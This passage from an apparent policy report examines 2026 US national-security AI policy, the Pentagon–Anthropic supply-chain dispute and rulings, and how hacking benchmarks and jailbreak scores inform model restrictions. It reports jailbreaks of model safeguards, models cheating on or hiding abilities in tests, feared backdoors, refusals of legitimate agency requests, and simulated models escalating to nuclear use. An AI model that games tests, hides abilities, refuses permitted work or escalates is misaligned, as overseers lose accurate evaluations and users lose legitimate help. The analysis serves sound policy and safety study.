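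The privacy group EPIC was harsher. Four days after the signing, it wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. EPIC has a point on surveillance. NSPM-11 forbids only unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and the law dates from a time when agencies could collect far more than they could read. If an agency lawfully buys location records for millions of phones, a team of analysts can follow a few hundred, but a model could follow them all, and the purchase would still be lawful.

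*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is more balanced. In it, two experts praise parts of the memo, identify gaps, and make recommendations for Congress.

The Department of Homeland Security has also loosened its own AI rules. It still forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. The officer must document the reasons and can't waive a law or government-wide policy.

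### The deadlines of September and October

Trump gave agencies four tasks to finish within 90 days, by September 3, and seven more within 120 days, by October 3. The most closely watched was an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as relatively obscure but central to the argument about military AI. The deadline appears to have passed without any public announcement of a new version, though the Pentagon may have finished one and kept it internal.

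The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A language model that ranks 200 targets for an officer to approve falls outside this definition, even if the officer has only seconds for each one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for a more modest update to the definitions.

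Outsiders can't easily tell what happened to most of the other tasks, partly because the annex is classified. A joint strategy on managing AI risk and a set of standard testing methods were both due in October, but White House officials review them before any publication. The clearest public sign of progress is the September advisory on Chinese distillation, though it covers only part of the work Trump asked to be done with companies.

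Most of the missing documents would define "controllable" and "rigorous" in terms a tester could apply. Congress has started writing its own rules, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported on the first of them in July.

### Two limits in a contract

By the time Trump signed NSPM-11, the Pentagon had spent months in a dispute with one of its suppliers over who decides how the military uses a model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the fullest public account of the dispute.

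American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

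In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. Hegseth's January strategy then made "any lawful use" standard wording for all the department's AI contracts.

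Both sides had good arguments. Decisions about lawful uses of force belong to elected leaders and the officers who answer to them, and a supplier's veto would be hard to reconcile with that. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a December meeting Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. Commanders couldn't plan around such a requirement. But requiring uses to be lawful only weakly limits autonomous weapons, because the main restriction on them is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. The limits in Anthropic's contract would have been among the few that the department couldn't change by itself. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

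At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it did not, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, because the label would imply that Anthropic endangers national security, while using the act would imply that the company is essential to it.

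Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

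### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate it |
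| Ruling | August 27: label unlawful | September 25: label upheld, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company didn't meet the statute's definition. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, see what the Pentagon asks it, or enforce its usage limits by technical means. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it didn't trust the company.

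The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law and reached the opposite result. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because the statute in Lin's case requires a bad motive and this one doesn't.

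Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had dropped its claim about tampering after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. That risk is real, because a developer can shape what a model refuses before anyone else sees it, and testing may not reveal everything, as the problem of evaluation awareness shows. But the same is true of every developer. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box" during the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Taken alone, the majority's reasoning would let the Pentagon exclude any AI company, because it can't fully inspect any company's models.

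Anthropic stands out for its open insistence on limits. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought this counted in the company's favour. She wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Thayer (2026) sided with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, and argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Nobody disputes that the Pentagon can choose its own suppliers, and such uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it is a weaker reason for a label that also binds other companies.

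Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

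### A risk to the Pentagon and a tool for the NSA

On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and other parts of the Pentagon were removing Anthropic's older models at the time.

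These decisions can be sensibly reconciled. A team that uses Mythos to look for flaws in its own software loses little if the model refuses a request, and people can check each flaw before they repair it. An officer directing a strike may have no time to check anything or find a substitute. Anthropic's two limits also didn't apply to cyber defence. In early April no other company had released a model that could match Mythos at hacking, so the NSA would have lost a lot by not using it. NSPM-11 later gave agencies a formal way to use a model in this way, through one-year exceptions.

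This reasoning supports keeping Claude out of weapons and combat planning, but it doesn't explain why Trump told every agency to stop using it, which led the housing finance regulator to announce it was dropping Anthropic's products. It also doesn't fit the reasons Michael gave in March, when he called Anthropic a "hostile party" whose model might contain hidden backdoors. An agency that believed this would be unlikely to run the company's most powerful hacking model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew the same conclusion from the government's interest in Mythos.

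### How reliable are the models at military work?

The dispute rested on claims about reliability, but very little evidence of it is public. Before a new Claude model goes into use, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's. The Pentagon hasn't published the results. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over usage limits, its government customers had given only positive feedback, and the government didn't dispute this. Such feedback is some evidence that a tool is useful, but customers may not notice its errors, especially in intelligence work, where the right answer often stays unknown for years.

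There is more evidence of refusals. In 2025 Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. A disease agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, but safeguards built for the public can't always distinguish its requests from harmful ones. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that supports the Pentagon, reports that the appeal record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic later resolved those as well, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The refusals still show why a military user might fear a model trained to be careful with the public.

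In a 2024 academic experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight fictional countries in a simulated crisis. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and a simulated crisis with nothing at stake may not show how a model would advise a real general. But the experiment tested judgement under pressure, which ordinary question sets don't.

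Some of the military's own rules are more cautious than Hegseth's strategy. Pentagon software guidance, in force since September 8, treats AI-written code as "unverified input". MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must approve any AI-written change to functions critical to security or safety, and that teams must record which models they used. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, wanted similar care with weapons. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that he told a conference he could imagine AI choosing targets in future, but that people first need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Anthropic had said roughly the same about Claude.

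## Do the assessments justify the decisions built on them?

There was little public evidence of how often models fail when the Pentagon adopted them in 2026, or of how badly Fable 5's safeguards had failed when the Commerce Department forced it off the market. Officials can be right to act on limited evidence when waiting could do harm. But moving from a test result to a decision takes several steps of reasoning, which officials have rarely written down.

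### The argument for restriction

The argument for keeping a model from the public needs five premises:

1. The model showed a dangerous ability in tests.
2. That ability carries over to real attacks.
3. Attackers could not get similar help elsewhere.
4. The restriction hampers attackers more than defenders.
5. Defenders use the time gained.

If any of these five claims is false, the restriction does little good. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three. A one-in-three chance of preventing a very damaging attack can still justify a restriction that places little burden on customers. That burden varies a lot, and it was much smaller for OpenAI's 13-day preview than for the June 12 directive.

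### What does a hacking score measure?

The scores behind the 2026 restrictions were high. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls a benchmark internally valid if high-scoring agents are capable and low-scoring ones are not. Cheating and recalling memorized code both weaken that link, and testers have found models doing both. Models that suspect they are being tested are a smaller problem here. They can hide abilities, which makes low scores less reassuring, but they can't fake abilities they lack, so high scores are unaffected.

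A score can also credit the model with work that other software did. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw-finding system built around a tiny model with 1.2 billion parameters, which found all nine weaknesses in a test program. Without the hand-written parts, such as a collection of known exploits, the same model found none that could be confirmed by a crash. This was only one test program, but the paper also cites a set of 89 tasks on which one model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the software around it. A government that sets a threshold for a model therefore has to decide which tools the model gets.

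The same researchers studied how well jailbreak scores track harm, which matters because a jailbreak set off the June directive. They ran 225 automated attacks on each of two older models. An AI judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but a researcher who read those answers found no usable harmful instructions in any of them. The judge had often mistaken neatly structured refusals for compliance. That researcher found harmful content in 45.8% of the attacks on GPT-4o. Only one person read the answers, but automated graders using a published rubric ranked the two models the same way. A report that someone bypassed a model's safeguards is incomplete unless it also describes what the model then produced.

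### From a test to an attack

External validity, or whether a score predicts behaviour outside the test, is a separate question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that standard benchmarks often overestimate how useful a system will be in changing, real-world settings. The next step is to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies into one estimate of risk, a problem that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved.

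The best evidence that the model's ability to find flaws carried over to real products comes from defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic bars from its models. A Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month before the launch, and its disclosures more than doubled afterwards relative to the Chinese firms. The increase was largest for high-impact flaws. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase in disclosures was only about 40% and less certain, perhaps because those firms also had good AI tools.

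It is harder to show that the ability to attack carries over. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents, in which defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws and attackers gained initial access through 28.3%. When the defenders also had to keep their systems running and stop every intrusion, the gap was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to distinguish a balance from a moderate advantage.

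*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits a claim that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made in early October. Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A burst of critical flaw disclosures in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. By October 30 Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. To show that attackers need more than an exploit, Lambert cites a web page that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, which could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

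### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A model that can write a working exploit adds very little risk if a free model can write the same exploit for the same price.

In the central dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws, while officials were judging what the model could do without its safeguards. Riegler and colleagues think the two sides could not settle it because there was no agreed way to measure how much the bypass added. Anthropic's draft severity scale would supply one. It gives a jailbreak zero if a public tool produces an equivalent result in reasonable time, with equivalent software and no extra expert help. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June bypass would have scored zero or close to it. Using the scale, officials would also have had to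 say what they thought that account left out.

The comparison with freely available models changes every few months. In April, attackers had no free equal to Mythos Preview, so its marginal risk was substantial. By late August they had GLM-5.3, which at least one American developer thought could build exploits about as well. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. A licence rule for an American model does not restrict a Chinese model that someone has already downloaded. The newest American models are still well ahead, however. The Decoder reports that the leading ones averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in July, compared with 32% for Kimi K3.

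Attackers do use freely available models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike, a security firm, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. They also report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of recent models, and that China's commerce ministry has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If those efforts work, the free alternatives will improve more slowly and restricting an American model will achieve more.

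A government that judges each new model only by its marginal risk would never act on a series of small increases, even if they added up to a large one. If five developers in turn each release a model that raises the risk by 10%, each can truthfully say that it added little, but the total risk has risen by 61%.

### Who loses more when access closes?

*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that restriction mainly hurts defenders. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, whose owners monitor use and block abuse, when they can download an open model and remove its refusals. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. On this view, strong closed models should be widely available, with monitoring and a fast response to abuse.

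Saxe is probably right about a model with good safeguards. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says he expects a major AI-enabled terrorist attack to come from an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. But this argument depends on the quality of the safeguards, and in May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. A restriction that lasts until such safeguards exist is easier to defend than an open-ended one.

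The number of defenders who keep access also matters. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model makes defence narrow and dependent on a vendor's private choices. It prefers schemes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies identities and has grown to thousands of individual defenders. Glasswing's benefits did spread somewhat beyond its partners. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers without access. Those who had worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code.

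Restricting by nationality fits this premise poorly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that allied defenders need the same abilities that justify a restriction. A British hospital runs much the same software as an American one, but the June directive made no exception for allies.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) finds, using a game-theory model, that giving defenders a head start beats both immediate public release and an embargo. Its estimates of what AI can do came partly from language models, so the paper is best read as a clear statement of the reasoning for a head start. That reasoning supports Glasswing but not the shutdown of June 12, which took the new models away from defenders as well.

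### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders get access to the model 30 days before anyone else.

| | Flaws left on day 30 | Day 120 | Day 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders fix 20 a day | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Defenders fix 5 a day | 850 | 400 | 0 |
| Defenders lose access too | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the public version released on day 30 has no effective safeguards, attackers can start using it to look for the remaining flaws that day. If the safeguards hold, attackers have to wait for an open-weight model of equal ability. UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months puts that between about day 120 and day 210. For organisations that are slow to fix flaws, those extra months matter much more than the 30-day head start.

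The example leaves out a lot:

- Defenders get all 1,000 findings at once. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats finding and fixing as separate bottlenecks, so hiring more people to write fixes doesn't help when finding is the slow part.
- A fix counts as soon as someone writes it. Many users install fixes late, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was.
- Every flaw is equally dangerous, although an attacker may need only one good one.
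- Defenders who lose access could still find some of the flaws with older models, as Glasswing partners could in June.

### Did defenders use the time?

In practice, the answer depends on who fixes the flaws. By May, Anthropic was reporting that progress was limited by checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than by finding them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some volunteer maintainers of open-source software asked the company to report more slowly. On November 2, a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, 5,087 reported to maintainers and 629 fixed. If all 629 fixes came after the April launch, they averaged about three a day.

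Large companies did much better. Mosk found that vendors fixed flaws about as quickly as before, even as disclosures doubled. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Companies using the public model Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Volunteers would therefore benefit more from money and staff than from a longer head start.

There is no sign yet of fewer attacks, which would be the real proof. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to the share for Chinese firms. But Mosk attributes the fall to the firms disclosing many more flaws while the number exploited stayed about the same. The number exploited is small, so the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. The data also can't show what would have happened if Anthropic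 had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

### Does being first reduce the risk?

The argument for speed should be examined in the same way. In 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks argues that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

The strongest version of the argument applies the reasoning of Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, to hacking. If rivals will reach each level of capability within months, it is better for an American company to get there first and lend the model to defenders. The events of 2026 fit this quite well. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and GLM-5.3, a roughly comparable open model, followed in late August. Between those dates, the Glasswing firms found and fixed flaws that had been in their products for years. If Anthropic had paused instead, those flaws would still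 have been there when GLM-5.3 came out.

The lead has to last long enough to be useful. 80,000 Hours puts it at about six and a half months across dozens of tests. In the invented example, defenders who fix five flaws a day need 200 days, about the whole lead. Racing may also do little to lengthen the lead. If Chinese developers partly keep up by copying American models and renting American chips, they speed up when the leaders do. In that case, restricting chips could protect the lead without a race. The United States already has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The argument also assumes that rivals won't slow down whatever happens. China's proposed export ban is some evidence that Beijing sees dangers of its own, although one analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks it mostly wants to control a strategic asset.

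A country's lead is also worth little if it builds models faster than it secures its laboratories and a rival steals them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which judged that neither data centres nor AI laboratories were secure enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a powerful model.

Racing can also use up the testing time that a lead provides. A country six months ahead could give testers one month and defenders two, and still be three months ahead. If it treats every month of delay as a loss, it gets no more warning than a country level with its rivals. The Trump administration has used some of the lead for reviews of up to 30 days, but it cut that limit from 90 days and set up a Pentagon board to waive testing rules. Companies can choose to slow down. In October, Harvard Gazette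 reported that OpenAI had announced it would pause training of its most advanced models over safety concerns.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Classification protects information that should stay secret, including unused test tasks, lists of unfixed flaws and nuclear secrets. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a model cheated, whether officials compared it with existing tools, or whether they applied the same threshold to two companies. Marginal risk is especially hard to check because it depends on comparing a model with existing tools, and officials have published neither side of that comparison for any restricted model.

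Developers also withhold information. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The ExploitBench scores are evidence against that denial, at least for exploiting flaws. Later checks showed that his complaint about the missing details was fair. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%. In April, reviewers paid by Anthropic had agreed much more closely with Claude's ratings. Maintainers know best how people use their software, though they may also prefer to see their own flaws as minor.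 Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

Anthropic has one good method for letting outsiders check a secret once it is released. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full text. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic's ledger of hashes had 7,349 entries in early November. Agencies could publish a hash of a classified threshold or assessment and release the text years later. The hash would show that officials hadn't rewritten their reasons afterwards, but it wouldn't show whether the reasons were good.

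### Who gains from which description?

Most of those who describe the risk have an interest in how it is described. A developer that calls its model dangerous also advertises the model's power, and may win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In April Anthropic stressed how dangerous Mythos Preview was, and in June it stressed how little the Fable 5 bypass had exposed. The statements are consistent, because one concerned the model and the other a gap in its safeguards, but each helped the company at the time. Companies that sell closed models benefit when officials worry about open ones. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* complains that leaders of closed-model companies call their open competitors inherently risky. Developers of open models also have an interest, since they benefit when people think marginal risk is low.

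Agencies also have an interest in what the assessments conclude. A more alarming assessment supports a larger budget. A Federation of American Scientists memo, for example, cites catastrophic risks to argue for raising CAISI's annual budget from $10 million to between $67 million and $155 million, an increase that may well be needed. The NSA gains early access to strong hacking models if officials agree that such models need a review. Officials who have promised to win the AI race benefit when the danger looks manageable.

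All of this affects how much a claim should change anyone's mind, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would issue a warning 80% of the time if its model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are also good publicity. Someone who thought the model was 50% likely to be dangerous should raise that only to about 57% after a warning. A positive result from an outside test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would raise it to about 89%. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes how people treat developers' warnings either as proof of danger or as a ploy to slow spending, and a statement that fits both readings is weak evidence for either. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic, reported a fault in Anthropic's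 product, and UK AISI published the incident in which its own test attacked real developers.

### Deciding before there is proof

Officials can reasonably reply to much of this that they can't wait for a published study when a model may already be helping attackers. Mosk's paper, for example, appeared seven months after Glasswing began. In June the government feared that people it had not approved could access Fable 5's hacking abilities, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If that fear had been right, each day of argument would have increased the danger, and so would publishing the bypass to prove the point.

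That reply justifies acting quickly but not keeping the reasons secret afterwards. By convention, security researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after they find it, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner, which gives users time to protect themselves. A similar rule for restrictions would have let the Commerce Department act on June 12 and required it to publish its technical case by about September 10. By early December it still hadn't done so, although it had lifted the controls and Anthropic had blocked the technique five months earlier. *Sovereign by necessity?* also urges governments to publish their criteria and process, which they can do before any emergency. Without the technical case, outsiders can't tell whether the June decision was a reasonable precaution that turned out to be unnecessary or a mistake that officials could have avoided at the time.
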